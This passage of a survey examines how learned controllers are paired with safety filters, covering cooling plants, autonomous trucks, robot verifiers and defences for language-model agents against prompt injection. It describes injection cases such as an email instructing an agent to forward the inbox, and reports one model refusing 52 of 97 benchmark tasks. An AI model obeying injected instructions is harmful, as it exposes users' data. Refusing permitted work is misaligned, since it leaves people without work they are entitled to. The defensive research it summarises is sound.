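where μ is the average of the ten networks' forecasts, σ is their standard deviation, and α sets the safety margin. Luo and colleagues used α = 1. Suppose the water must not exceed 45°F (about 7°C). A combination with an average forecast of 44.2°F and a standard deviation of 0.5 passes, because the sum is 44.7. One with an average of 44.6°F and a standard deviation of 0.8 fails, because the sum is 45.4. The margin therefore grows when the networks disagree. But networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake, and σ is then small although the forecast is wrong.

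Luo and colleagues used hand-written rules to set the number of running chillers, because that decision needed a longer forecast than the networks could give. To limit wear, a chiller must not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so turning one off is safe only if the others can meet the cooling demand for that long.

The researchers measured the savings by alternating daily between BCOOLER and Trane's controller for three months at each site. They ignored the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and demand for cooling. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. It saved more in cool weather and when demand was low, since equipment running near full capacity gives the controller fewer choices. Engineers had tuned Trane's controller before the tests, so savings at a typical plant might be larger.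 Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, treats the results as two field experiments rather than evidence of a broad, lasting rollout.

BCOOLER kept temperatures and other readings within their limits most of the time, about as often as Trane's controller did. Some violations occurred because the limits were too strict for either controller to meet.

### Limits on settings and limits on results

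BCOOLER's limits on settings hold whatever the networks predict, because ordinary software enforces them before the networks score any options. At one site, a chiller's target temperature had to be between 40°F and 52°F, so even an untrained network couldn't make BCOOLER request 60°F.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the limits on future readings hold only if the forecasts are right. They add that perhaps no controller can guarantee such limits, because the weather and other influences are partly random. The building managers accepted a small number of violations.

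The two types of limit can differ when a sensor is miscalibrated. The water supplied to the buildings was not supposed to exceed 45°F, as measured by a sensor in the main pipe. The chillers' internal sensors read 2°F higher than that sensor, so water from a chiller set to 45°F measured only 43°F in the main pipe. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the supply to exactly 45°F.

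This met every limit but left no margin for error. Luo and colleagues report that recalibrating sensors can suddenly change their readings. If a technician had corrected the chiller's sensor, the same 47°F setting would have produced water 2°F over the limit until BCOOLER adjusted. If the sensor in the main pipe was the faulty one, the water was already too warm even though the sensor's reading was within the limit.

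Forecasts can also be accurate on past data but useless for choosing between settings. Trane's controller follows fixed rules, so many settings hardly varied in the historical records. Networks trained on those records predicted well from the weather and other readings without using the settings. A filter that relies on such a network gets the same forecast for every combination of settings, so it accepts or rejects them all.

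Luo and colleagues found this problem by changing one setting at a time and comparing the change in the forecast with what cooling engineers expected. They then gave the networks fewer inputs and trained them only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, although they had about ten times as much from Trane's controller.

The limits also needed revising, because the building managers had never had to write them all down. Sometimes the limits conflicted and no combination of settings met them all, so BCOOLER returned control to Trane's controller. In other cases, Trane's controller used settings that BCOOLER's limits prohibited. The researchers and Trane relaxed limits that turned out to be unnecessarily strict.

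### How choosing the cheapest option defeats a good filter

A filter that makes few mistakes overall can still let the chooser make a bad choice almost every time. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidates would break a temperature limit, and the filter misses 2% of those. On average, 2 bad candidates get through along with the 900 good ones, so a random pick is bad about 0.2% of the time.

But cooling the water less saves energy, so the candidates that let it get too warm may also use the least energy. If they do, a chooser that minimises energy use picks a bad candidate whenever at least one gets through the filter. With 100 bad candidates and an independent 2% chance of missing each, it picks a bad one in 87% of decisions. As with kernels that pass weak tests, more candidates raise the risk. Even with only 1,000 candidates, 100 of them bad, keeping the risk to 1% would take a filter that misses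 no more than about 0.01% of the bad ones.

In practice, errors are correlated because similar settings get similar forecasts, so bad candidates tend to pass the screen in groups or not at all. Selection also does less harm when breaking a limit doesn't save energy. BCOOLER's record was far better than this worst case, but the tests were too short to show which of its precautions were responsible.

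Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees*, note that optimisation software systematically exploits small errors in learned constraints. They add a margin using conformal prediction, which measures a model's errors on data not used for training and sets the margin large enough to cover a chosen share of them, such as 90%. They prove that the resulting decisions meet the true limit with at least that probability. The proof assumes that passing the filter is unrelated to whether the margin covers the error, both among options that truly meet the limit and among those that don't. This assumption is demanding because a bad option can pass only if its error exceeds the margin.

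*Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (Thind, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests how letting an optimiser make the choice affects a conformal margin. It simulates two chemical plants and a water network, each with one learned constraint, and gives the optimiser many different objectives.

| Simulated system | Decisions that broke the limit, no margin | Decisions that broke the limit, with margin |
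|---|---|---|
| Methane reactor | 48.8% | 48.5% |
| Williams–Otto chemical plant | 36.6% | 35.2% |
| Hanoi water network | 50.7% | 48.5% |

The margin worked as intended on random inputs, covering the error on 89% to 94% of them. It barely changed the optimiser's decisions. In separate tests, it covered the error on as few as 17% of decisions.

Thind and colleagues then checked whether coverage had fallen because forecasts were worse near the limit, where the optimiser tends to end up. Coverage was almost always better for random inputs equally close to the limit than for the optimiser's decisions. When they changed the objective to pull the optimiser away from the limit, coverage recovered to 100% in 28 of 30 runs. Most of the loss therefore came from the optimiser's selection. Researchers have measured a similar effect in robots that choose among proposed movements.

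An example from the paper shows why a larger margin may not help. An option consists of two numbers, u and v, each between 0 and 1, and the true limit is u + v ≤ 1. The learned model ignores u and requires only v ≤ 1, so its error is u. A margin of 0.9 covers the error for 90% of random options and tightens the filter to v ≤ 0.1. About 5% of the options that pass still break the true limit. But a chooser that picks the largest allowed value of each number always picks u = 1 and v = 0.1, which add up to 1.1. Covering 99% of errors tightens the filter to v ≤ 0.01, and the chooser still breaks the limit every time, though by less, with a total of 1.01.

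### Ways to reduce the risk

In practice, a wider margin usually does help, but it worsens the objective. Thind and colleagues raised the intended coverage from 90% to 99%. With one type of forecasting model, the margin covered the errors on the optimiser's decisions, but the objective was 20% to 26% worse. With a neural network, coverage still fell short. In BCOOLER, increasing α would make the filter stricter mainly where the ten networks disagree, so it would do little about mistakes they share.

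Engineers can also test the margin on the decisions the chooser makes. Thind and colleagues fix a margin, run the optimiser on 300 new problems and check each decision in a simulator. They certify the margin if at most 19 decisions break the limit. With 95% confidence, every margin certified this way leads to violations in at most 12% of decisions. They checked 22 certified margins on further problems, and none had a violation rate above 5%. The eight rejected margins they checked had rates of 13% to 20%.

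This method took 1,800 simulator runs to choose and certify one margin. The certificate applies only to similar problems and the same optimiser. BCOOLER's developers had no accurate simulator and retrained the networks every day, so each certificate would have expired within a day.

Another precaution is to keep choices close to past experience, where forecasts are more reliable. *Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)* (2026) tested an optimiser that relied on a single model of the whole problem, which chose an option that badly broke the true limit, against one that moved in steps through regions with plenty of data, which found an option with almost no violation. BCOOLER similarly generated most of its candidates close to the current settings. But staying near the data isn't always enough. When Thind and colleagues confined their optimiser to a box around the training data,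 20% to 39% of its decisions still broke the limit.

Checks at the site can stop a faulty or corrupted command from reaching the equipment, even if all the cloud software is wrong. But a local check that covers only the settings can't detect that a permitted combination will make the water too warm in ten minutes. It needs its own forecast to catch that, preferably one that doesn't share the main network's data and errors. Correcting the chosen action can work much better than relying on training alone. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) cites a cooling controller that first learned by imitation and then had its actions corrected before use. It broke temperature limits far less often than controllers that learned only from penalties.

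The last protection is to return control to the ordinary controller. This happened automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount, and its developers or Trane could also switch it off. After a manual shutdown, someone at Trane had to switch it on again. Returning control doesn't prevent the first violation, but water and air usually warm slowly enough for the ordinary controller to correct the problem before it does harm.

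## Trucks and robots that choose among proposed movements

When a cooling plant's controller makes a mistake, another controller usually has time to take over. But a truck on a motorway covers about 30 metres a second, so its software has to reject a dangerous movement before the truck begins it. Planners for trucks and robots often generate many possible movements, predict where each would lead, and pick one.

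### Aurora's proposer and ranker

Aurora, an American company, makes software that drives heavy trucks. *AI Alignment* (Bagnell, 2024), by one of the company's founders, describes its planner as having two parts. A proposer generates a broad set of trajectories, each a path and the speed along it. A ranker scores them, and the truck starts to follow the one with the best score. The planner repeats this many times a second with new sensor data, so the truck usually follows only the beginning of a trajectory before it gets another.

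The proposer generates only trajectories that the truck could drive with its steering, throttle and brakes. These are safe by construction only in that narrow sense, since a truck can also drive into a wall. The ranker enforces more complex requirements, such as not avoiding one expected collision by causing another. Bagnell adds that the ranker makes it easier to encode some invariants, which are rules meant to hold at every moment, such as never leaving the roadway. Many invariants cover events so rare that even expert drivers may never have seen them, such as wrong-way traffic on an interstate.

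In *Aurora’s Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, Aurora's chief executive, Urmson (2024), gives stopping at red lights as another invariant. Engineers write it into the software, so the truck doesn't have to learn the Texas traffic code from examples. Urmson doesn't say which part of the system enforces it, though from Bagnell's account it is probably the ranker.

A ranker can enforce a rule in two ways. If it discards every trajectory that runs a red light, the learned part can never choose one. If it only adds a large penalty, the truck could still run the light when every other trajectory scores worse. Neither post says which method Aurora uses, or what the truck does if every proposal breaks a rule.

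Traffic rules don't settle most driving decisions. Urmson's example is a lane change into a small gap, where the right choice depends on whether another driver is slowing down to make room and how soon the truck has to exit. Aurora learns such judgements from recordings of expert drivers. In the kind of model Bagnell describes, each trajectory τ in a scene s has a learned cost c(τ, s), and the costs determine probabilities:

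P(τ | s) = exp(−c(τ, s)) / Σ exp(−c(τ′, s)),

where the sum runs over all the proposals τ′. Training adjusts the costs to make the experts' trajectories as probable as possible. If keeping speed costs 1, slowing down costs 2 and changing lanes costs 3, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. If the expert in that scene slowed down to let a car join the road, training lowers the cost of slowing down relative to the other two. For situations that human drivers rarely meet, Aurora has people label simulated ones.

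### What the rules take for granted

The planner applies the red-light rule to what the truck's perception software reports, so the truck can drive through a red light that the software classifies as green.

Bagnell (2024), in *AI Transparency*, argues that engineers can find and fix such errors because the system makes separate, readable predictions. If a truck fails to move off at a green light, they can check whether it missed the light, misread the colour, wrongly expected another driver to cross its path, or made a bad decision from correct information. They can also test how well the truck recognises light colours without covering every possible combination of surrounding traffic, although the red-light rule still can't correct a misread light.

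Aurora's posts describe its rules only in words. Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology, published a mathematical set in 2017 under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. One formula gives the smallest safe gap between a vehicle and the one in front:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

Here v is the speed of the rear vehicle and u the speed of the front one. The rear driver or computer takes a time ρ to react, during which the rear vehicle may accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front vehicle brakes at a rate of at most B. The first three terms add up to the rear vehicle's longest possible stopping distance, and the last is the front vehicle's shortest possible stopping distance. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

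Take a truck following a car, both at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 1, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. Then

d = 15 + 0.1 + 116.3 − 56.3 ≈ 75 metres.

A planner could use this as a filter and reject every trajectory that brings the truck closer than d. If another car cuts in and makes the gap too small, Mobileye's rules require the truck to brake. A learned chooser could then pick freely among the remaining trajectories without running into the car in front, provided that the numbers in the formula are right. Small changes to them make a large difference:

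| What is really the case | Gap the truck needs |
|---|---|
| All the numbers are right | 75 m |
| The car is travelling at 25 m/s, not 30 | 92 m |
| The truck can brake at only 3 m/s² on a wet road | 114 m |
| The car hits an obstacle and stops at once | 131 m |

If the truck follows at 75 metres on the wet road and the car brakes as hard as it can, the truck hits it at about 55 km/h, although the software calculated that the gap was safe. And if the sensors place the car 10 metres too far away, the filter accepts a true gap of 65 metres. Engineers can assume weaker brakes and allow for sensor errors, but the truck has to leave a longer gap, and other drivers are more likely to move into it.

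### The case for end-to-end driving

Some developers prefer a single network that turns sensor data directly into driving commands. Engineers at Nvidia argued in 2016 that when a network learns the whole task at once, its internal steps adapt to whatever improves the driving. In a system with separate stages, people instead design each stage to meet a goal they have picked, such as finding lane markings.

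Proponents also argue that fixed stages lose information. A perception stage might report a pedestrian's position and speed but not the glance over the shoulder that shows they intend to cross. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, said in 2025 that human values are hard to write down as rules. Elluswamy gave the example of a car that could drive through a large puddle or avoid it by briefly using the oncoming lane. A rule against entering that lane is usually sensible but may be wrong on an empty road with a clear view.

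Rules also can't cover every situation. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) calls this a safety risk of conventional planners and reports promising results from learned ones in unusual scenes and in interactions with other road users. The objection also applies to Aurora's design, where an invariant against leaving the roadway could rule out driving onto the grass verge when that is the only way round a crash.

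Urmson accepts that learned systems will outperform hand-engineered ones as computing power grows, but argues that a network trained only to imitate people will copy their bad habits, such as rolling through stop signs. Its developers will then have to patch its output with rule after rule. Bagnell reports that Aurora built and tested its own fully end-to-end systems. When one makes a mistake, engineers can only retrain it on more data and hope the problem is gone. Both have a commercial interest in the argument, and their posts include no measured comparison of the two approaches.

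In practice the approaches overlap. Hu and colleagues note that developers often limit learned planners on real roads to higher-level decisions, such as when to change lanes, and keep conventional methods underneath as a safeguard. An end-to-end network could also propose a trajectory for separate software to check, but that software would need its own information about the road.

### Aurora's record on the road

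Aurora began regular driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025, when its trucks had covered just over 1,200 miles without a driver (Aurora, 2025). It soon put a person back behind the wheel. A spokesperson told Heavy Duty Trucking that the decision was not due to safety concerns or a newly discovered technical problem.

Aurora (2025) reported 20,000 driverless miles by the end of June, when its trucks were about to start driving at night as well. The total had passed 100,000 by October, according to FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso*, and had reached nearly 440,000 by the summer of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight*. The cab was not always empty on these driverless trips. Late in 2025, Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue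 in Q3* still gave the second quarter of 2026 as the planned start for freight without a driver in the cab. Aurora (2026) has since reported that its second fleet runs with nobody behind the wheel.

These figures all come from the company, as does its safety case, the structured argument that the trucks are safe enough to run on a given route. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes the safety case as internal and reports that it now covers ten routes. Aurora recreated 29 fatal crashes on a Texas interstate in simulation, and its *Driverless Not Ruleless* states that autonomous trucks would have avoided all of them. Even if the simulations are accurate, they show only that the software would avoid crashes that human drivers had. The software might still cause crashes that humans would not.

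There is little independent evidence about safety. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles to the US road-safety regulator, which gives outsiders some data to examine. Fung (2026), in *The Most Polite Trucker in America Is a Driverless 18-Wheeler*, describes trucks that let cars join a busy road and changed lanes to make room for a stopped vehicle, but a few good manoeuvres don't show how safe the trucks are overall.

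The distance is also too short to reveal much about fatal crashes. Large trucks in the United States are involved in between one and two fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so fewer than 0.01 would be expected in 440,000 miles. Even a record with no crashes over that distance would be statistically compatible with a fatal-crash rate hundreds of times higher than that of human drivers.

### Picking the best of many robot actions

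Laboratory robots can repeat a task often enough for researchers to measure how well selection works. Many now use vision-language-action models, networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Such a model can produce several different movements from the same input, and a second program, called a verifier, can choose among them.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated robot arm. The arm had to move objects around a table without touching obstacles or simulated human hands, and sometimes had to grip an object in a particular way. At each decision, the model proposed N short movements. The verifier simulated each one for five control steps and gave it a score, half for safety and half for progress. The arm then carried out the movement with the highest score.

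The researchers gave the verifier three kinds of error, one at a time. In the first, its forecasts of where objects would be were off by random amounts, typically about 10 centimetres in each direction. In the other two, its simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. They ran 60 tasks ten times each, for a total of 600 attempts per condition:

| Verifier | N | Completed safely | Broke a safety rule |
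|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Perfect | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Wrong object positions | 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Arm too weak | 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Arm too strong | 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% |

On average, an imperfect verifier was slightly better than none, but it lost much of the benefit of a perfect one. On some tasks, adding candidates made the results worse. In the hardest tasks involving human hands, with a simulated arm that responded too strongly, safe completion fell from 82% to 70% as the number of candidates rose from 30 to 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. Khattar and colleagues chose this group of tasks after seeing the results, though the decline remained when they added more runs.

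Even the perfect verifier allowed some violations, because its score let progress outweigh safety. Five steps may also be too few to detect the dead ends that shields avoid. The researchers therefore also examined a stricter rule, which admits only movements with no predicted violation and then picks the one that makes the most progress. The admitted movements are predicted-safe in the same sense as the options for cooling plants.

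They applied the strict rule to saved decisions from the runs with wrong object positions. With 5 candidates, it picked a movement that was really unsafe in 95 decisions. With 75, it did so in 161, since a larger set gives the chooser more of the filter's mistakes to select from. The number of decisions in which no candidate passed went the other way:

| Candidates | Decisions in which none passed |
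|---|---|
| 5 | 268 |
| 10 | 68 |
| 30 | 3 |
| 50 | 0 |
| 75 | 0 |

The second trend may explain part of the first. When the filter approves no candidate, the robot can stop or call for help. With 50 or more candidates, the filter always approved at least one, so the robot would never have done either. Some of the extra unsafe choices may have come from situations where the first 5 candidates had all failed. Khattar and colleagues left decisions without an approved candidate out of their count of unsafe choices. They did not test whether stopping would have been safe, and an arm that stops halfway through handing over an object may still be in someone's way.

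In some conditions, the robot did better when it picked at random among the candidates, favoring those with higher scores, instead of always taking the top one. With the arm that was too weak in simulation, the best setting raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% and cut violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. Random selection helped much less when object positions were wrong. The researchers also tried to find better weights for safety and progress. For wrong object positions, the fitted weight on safety was zero, which suggests that those safety forecasts were nearly useless for choosing a movement. Violations rose slightly with the fitted weights.

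### A small network with the last word

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) describes a different design, called FEARL, for robots that drive or walk to a target. A large model interprets the camera images and instructions, but outputs only a short list of numbers, z, each between −1 and 1. A small network with two layers of 32 units takes z and readings s from simple safety sensors, and picks the action.

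The small network is simple enough for software to analyse. The property under test has this form, where R is a set of dangerous sensor readings:

If s is in R, the network does not pick an action forbidden in R, for any z.

Because this covers every possible z, it holds even if the large model misreads the scene or hallucinates. For a wheeled indoor robot, s is a set of 11 distances that a laser scanner (LiDAR) measures across the 180 degrees in front of it. One rule forbids driving forward when the three central distances are all 20 centimetres or less. For a four-legged outdoor robot, s is its position and heading, and the rules forbid walking outwards within two metres of the edge of its area. The outdoor rules do not cover obstacles.

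As in Corsi's 2024 work on shielding, the analysis certifies a region of inputs in advance, and a shield corrects the network's actions only outside it. In simulation, this combination removed all violations:

| Simulated task | Inputs certified | Success without and with shield | Violations without and with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor, custom large model | 78.9% | 73.1%, 71.3% | 1.3%, 0% |
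| Indoor, vision-language-action model | 91.2% | 80.1%, 68.2% | 2.7%, 0% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 89.6%, 87.2% | 1.6%, 0% |

In the second task, the shield changed only 1.13% of actions, but the success rate fell by 12 percentage points. A few corrections at critical moments can keep a robot from reaching its target.

The certificate is probabilistic, and the software aims for 99.99% confidence that violations occur in at most 0.5% of the certified region by volume. A robot doesn't encounter all inputs equally often, so Corsi and colleagues prove an upper limit on how often it breaks the rules. The limit is 0.5% times the certified share of inputs times D, where D is how many times as often the robot encounters its most frequent inputs as it would if all inputs were equally likely. For the first indoor task, the limit is 0.4% if D = 1 but 39% if D = 100. When a robot spends most of its time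 in a few kinds of situation, the absence of violations in the tests is better evidence than this limit.

Corsi and colleagues also tested a version of the indoor system on a real robot. With the shield, the robot reached its target in 61.1% of 18 runs and never collided. Without the shield, it succeeded equally often but collided in 27.8% of runs. With only 18 shielded runs, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 15%. In one failure, a tracking device gave the wrong position and the robot lost its way, but it kept avoiding obstacles because the safety rules used only the LiDAR.

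The LiDAR readings can be wrong too. If a beam returns no valid reading, the software sets that distance to three metres, the maximum. A surface that reflects no light back to the scanner would therefore count as open space, and the small network could drive into it without breaking any of its rules.

The rules also have gaps that no analysis of the network would find. As written, each applies only when at least two neighbouring beams are blocked, so a thin table leg that blocks one beam triggers none of them. In a narrow passage, two rules together forbid turning left, turning right and driving forward. These are the robot's only actions, so it has no permitted option unless engineers add a fallback such as stopping.

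Eleven distance readings can't reveal other hazards, such as a robot putting a glass down too close to the edge of a table. Corsi and colleagues leave rules for such hazards to future work.

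## Language-model agents that select from predefined actions

FEARL's indoor robot can only turn left, turn right or drive forward, so its designers could write rules for each action. An AI agent that manages someone's email has far more options. The agent is a language model connected to tools, functions that read a calendar, send a message or move money. The model reads a request, calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next.

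This loop exposes the agent to prompt injection. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as a single stream of text, and it can mistake one for the other. If someone asks an agent to summarise today's email and one message contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the agent may forward it. Developers train models to resist such instructions and use other models to detect them. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues point out that these methods offer no guarantee, and they propose instead limiting the agent so that text it has read from an untrusted source can't trigger any harmful action.

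### Choosing from a fixed list

The strictest of their six designs is the action-selector pattern. The model translates a request into one of a fixed list of tool calls, and the results of the call never go back to the model. Their example is a customer-service chatbot with three actions:

1. Give the customer a link to their last order.
2. Send the customer to the settings panel for changing a password.
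3. Send the customer to the settings panel for payment information.

The model only returns a number, and ordinary code does the rest. If that code takes the customer's identity from the login, "last order" always means the logged-in customer's last order. The guarantee φ is then that the chatbot changes no records and shows customers only their own orders. It holds for every chooser, including a model that a hostile prompt has taken over. At worst, a customer gets an unhelpful reply, such as a product link when they have forgotten their password.

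The chatbot can't help with requests its developers didn't foresee, so it needs a fallback, such as passing the customer to a human.

The list could also include a fourth action, "refund amount X to account Y". If a customer paid $80 for a lamp by card and has returned it, refunding $80 to that card is acceptable, but refunding $800, sending $80 to a stranger's account, or refunding the $80 twice is not. If the customer still has the lamp, even the first refund is unacceptable. The new action is one entry in the list, but with amounts of up to $1,000 in whole cents and a million accounts, it covers 100 billion options, of which at most 8,000 are acceptable for this lamp.

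The option set now has to depend on the state s, as it does with a shield. The only refunds it should contain are

A refund is acceptable if it goes to the card that paid for an order the logged-in customer has returned. The amount must be more than zero and no more than the price paid minus any amount already refunded.

Code can work this out from the company's records, without relying on anything the customer or the model writes. It can also stop the model from choosing X and Y, and offer "refund the lamp in full" only when the lamp is back in the warehouse, which makes the list of options short again. However, a human employee might refund only part of the price of a scratched table that the customer keeps. If the model may choose any amount up to the full price, a persuasive customer may get the full price every time, so the company should allow this only if it would tolerate that outcome.

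Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list the pattern as suitable for two of their ten example applications, a customer-service chatbot and an assistant that finds and organises files. It suits the file assistant poorly because an assistant limited to predefined commands can't look inside files, so it loses most of its ability to find, say, everything related to tax.

The other eight applications need to read material that the pattern hides from the model, or produce output too varied to list in advance. A booking assistant compares descriptions written by hotels, and a recruitment tool reads CVs. A programming agent writes code, and two medical chatbots give explanations in words.

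Some of these applications can read untrusted material and still give only restricted answers. To collect a month's invoices, an agent can start a separate copy of the model for each file and accept only "yes" or "no" from each copy. An attacker could write a file that is wrongly counted as an invoice, but they could do the same with a fake invoice. The file can't affect how the agent treats any other file.

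### Fixing the plan before reading the data

A looser design, plan-then-execute, lets the model choose a sequence of tool calls, but only before it reads anything untrusted. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks the model to "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe", and the model plans to read today's calendar and then email the result to John Doe's address.

The agent is guaranteed to take these two steps and no others. An outsider who sends the user a calendar invitation containing hostile instructions can't make the agent delete files or write to anyone else, but the invitation can change the text of the email. John Doe might receive a schedule with a meeting missing, or what looks like a trusted employee's request to approve a payment. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) gives a similar example, in which an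 agent follows its plan perfectly and sends the chief executive a summary that contains a phishing attack.

A plan protects more when it fixes more of each tool call. In the schedule example, the user named the recipient, so the plan could fix it in advance. If a plan fixes only which tools are called, even harmless-looking tools may do damage. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that a file assistant limited to searching for files and moving them could still be made to move private documents to a public drive.

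Del Rosario and colleagues recommend giving the agent only the tools for its current step, so that it can't send email while it is supposed to be using a calculator. They also want a person to approve irreversible steps, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions.

Some requests can't be planned in advance. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts requests by how much they leave to outside material. A request to change an address to a stated new one leaves nothing open. A request to pay the bill in a certain file leaves the amount and the payee open, while "do everything on my to-do list" leaves open the actions themselves. Requests of this last kind are the hardest to plan and were also the easiest to attack. With an older model and no defence, standard attacks on them succeeded in 87.5% of cases, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for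 the two more precise kinds.

### Writing the plan as a program

In the code-then-execute pattern, the plan is a computer program, which can include conditions and loops. For John Doe's schedule it might be:

```
events = read_calendar(today)
text = quarantined_model("format as a schedule", events)
send_email(to="john.doe@company.com", body=text)
```

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, the best-known system of this kind. A privileged model writes a program from only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. A quarantined model processes untrusted text, such as calendar entries, but can't call tools. The privileged model never receives the quarantined model's output and can only refer to it by a name, such as `text`.

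A conventional program, the interpreter, runs the code, records where each value came from, and can check a security policy before every tool call. For example, a policy can forbid emailing anything derived from a private file to anyone who isn't allowed to read that file. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how such checks can stop an attack that leaves the plan intact but alters a recipient's address or a file name.

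CaMeL with suitable policies guarantees more than a fixed plan does, since it also restricts who can receive which information. It still can't guarantee that John Doe's schedule is accurate, because the interpreter can trace a sentence to a calendar entry but can't check whether the entry is true.

Outsiders can also influence which parts of the program run. If the program emails a client whenever the calendar shows a meeting with that client, a false calendar entry can trigger the email. Each branch of the program must therefore be acceptable whatever the data contains, much as each of Dijkstra's guarded commands must be safe.

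CaMeL's guarantee is also narrower than the action selector's because the model writes the program, whereas engineers write the chatbot's three actions. A model that misunderstands the user, or that learned bad aims in training, can write a harmful program even when nobody is attacking. Only CaMeL's policies apply to every program the model might write. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists trust in the initial prompt as one of the system's gaps, and a user can paste hostile text into a request without noticing.

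### What CaMeL costs

Researchers usually test these defences on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. The tasks involve simulated banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

Other researchers have measured lower task completion rates for CaMeL, or larger drops in completion. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 tasks when there was no attack. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL to their test set-up, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Ma and colleagues compared ten defences and found CaMeL the most effective overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of their five models.

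In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a version of AgentDojo in which a coordinating agent hands parts of each task to specialised agents. They found that giving each agent its own copy of CaMeL does not protect the whole system. The coordinator can put text from an untrusted web page into its instructions to another agent. That agent treats the instructions as a trusted user request, so its privileged model reads the hostile text and may base its plan on it.

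Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Both versions completed fewer tasks than undefended agents did:

| Model | No defence | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, tasks it did not refuse | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
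| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks, so its row covers only the other 45. Most failures under CaMeL occurred because the model had to commit to a program before it saw any data. An ordinary agent could add a step if a tool's result showed it was necessary, but CaMeL could only follow branches already in the program. The strongest models lost the least, presumably because their programs cover more of what can happen.

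Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without a defence, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without a defence, so in this test CaMeL had no security benefit for it that could offset the loss of usefulness. However, 949 failed attacks are statistically compatible with a success rate of up to 0.4%, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers who adapted their methods beat every leading model tested. CaMeL's restriction on new actions also covers attacks that nobody has tried yet, provided that the interpreter works as intended. The current interpreter can fail to track where a value came from when untrusted data affects it only by determining which branch runs.

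### Checking each call against written rules

A system can let the agent decide as it goes, rather than fix a plan in advance, and check every tool call against a policy. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes policies made of rules about tools and their arguments. A rule might allow Slack messages only if the recipient is "alice". Progent blocks any call that no rule allows and returns the reason to the agent so that it can try something else.

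Because the right policy depends on the task, a language model writes the first version from the user's request. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks listed in a certain email. At first, the policy allows only a search for that email. The email contains a request for a summary of recent Slack messages, so the policy must expand to allow reading mail and posting on Slack. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, the policy narrows to allow posts only to that name. If one of the messages then contains an instruction to forward the inbox, Progent blocks the call because no rule allows the agent to send email.

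The same channel that brings legitimate new tasks can bring hostile ones, so Progent treats growth and shrinkage differently. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. When the language model proposes a new policy P′, a logic solver checks whether

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

If a policy change only removes options, Progent applies it automatically. Any other change needs approval from a person or under a preset rule. This guarantees that the option set never grows without approval, even if an attack has manipulated the model that writes the policies.

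With an agent based on GPT-4o, Progent cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On another benchmark, ASB, it cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many tasks as it did without Progent. In these tests, every policy expansion was approved automatically, to imitate a careless user. When people reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6% of policy changes were expansions, so the reviewers had few to approve. In the *SecureClaw* tests, Progent completed 59 of the 97 tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL, but at least 20 of the 629 attacks succeeded.

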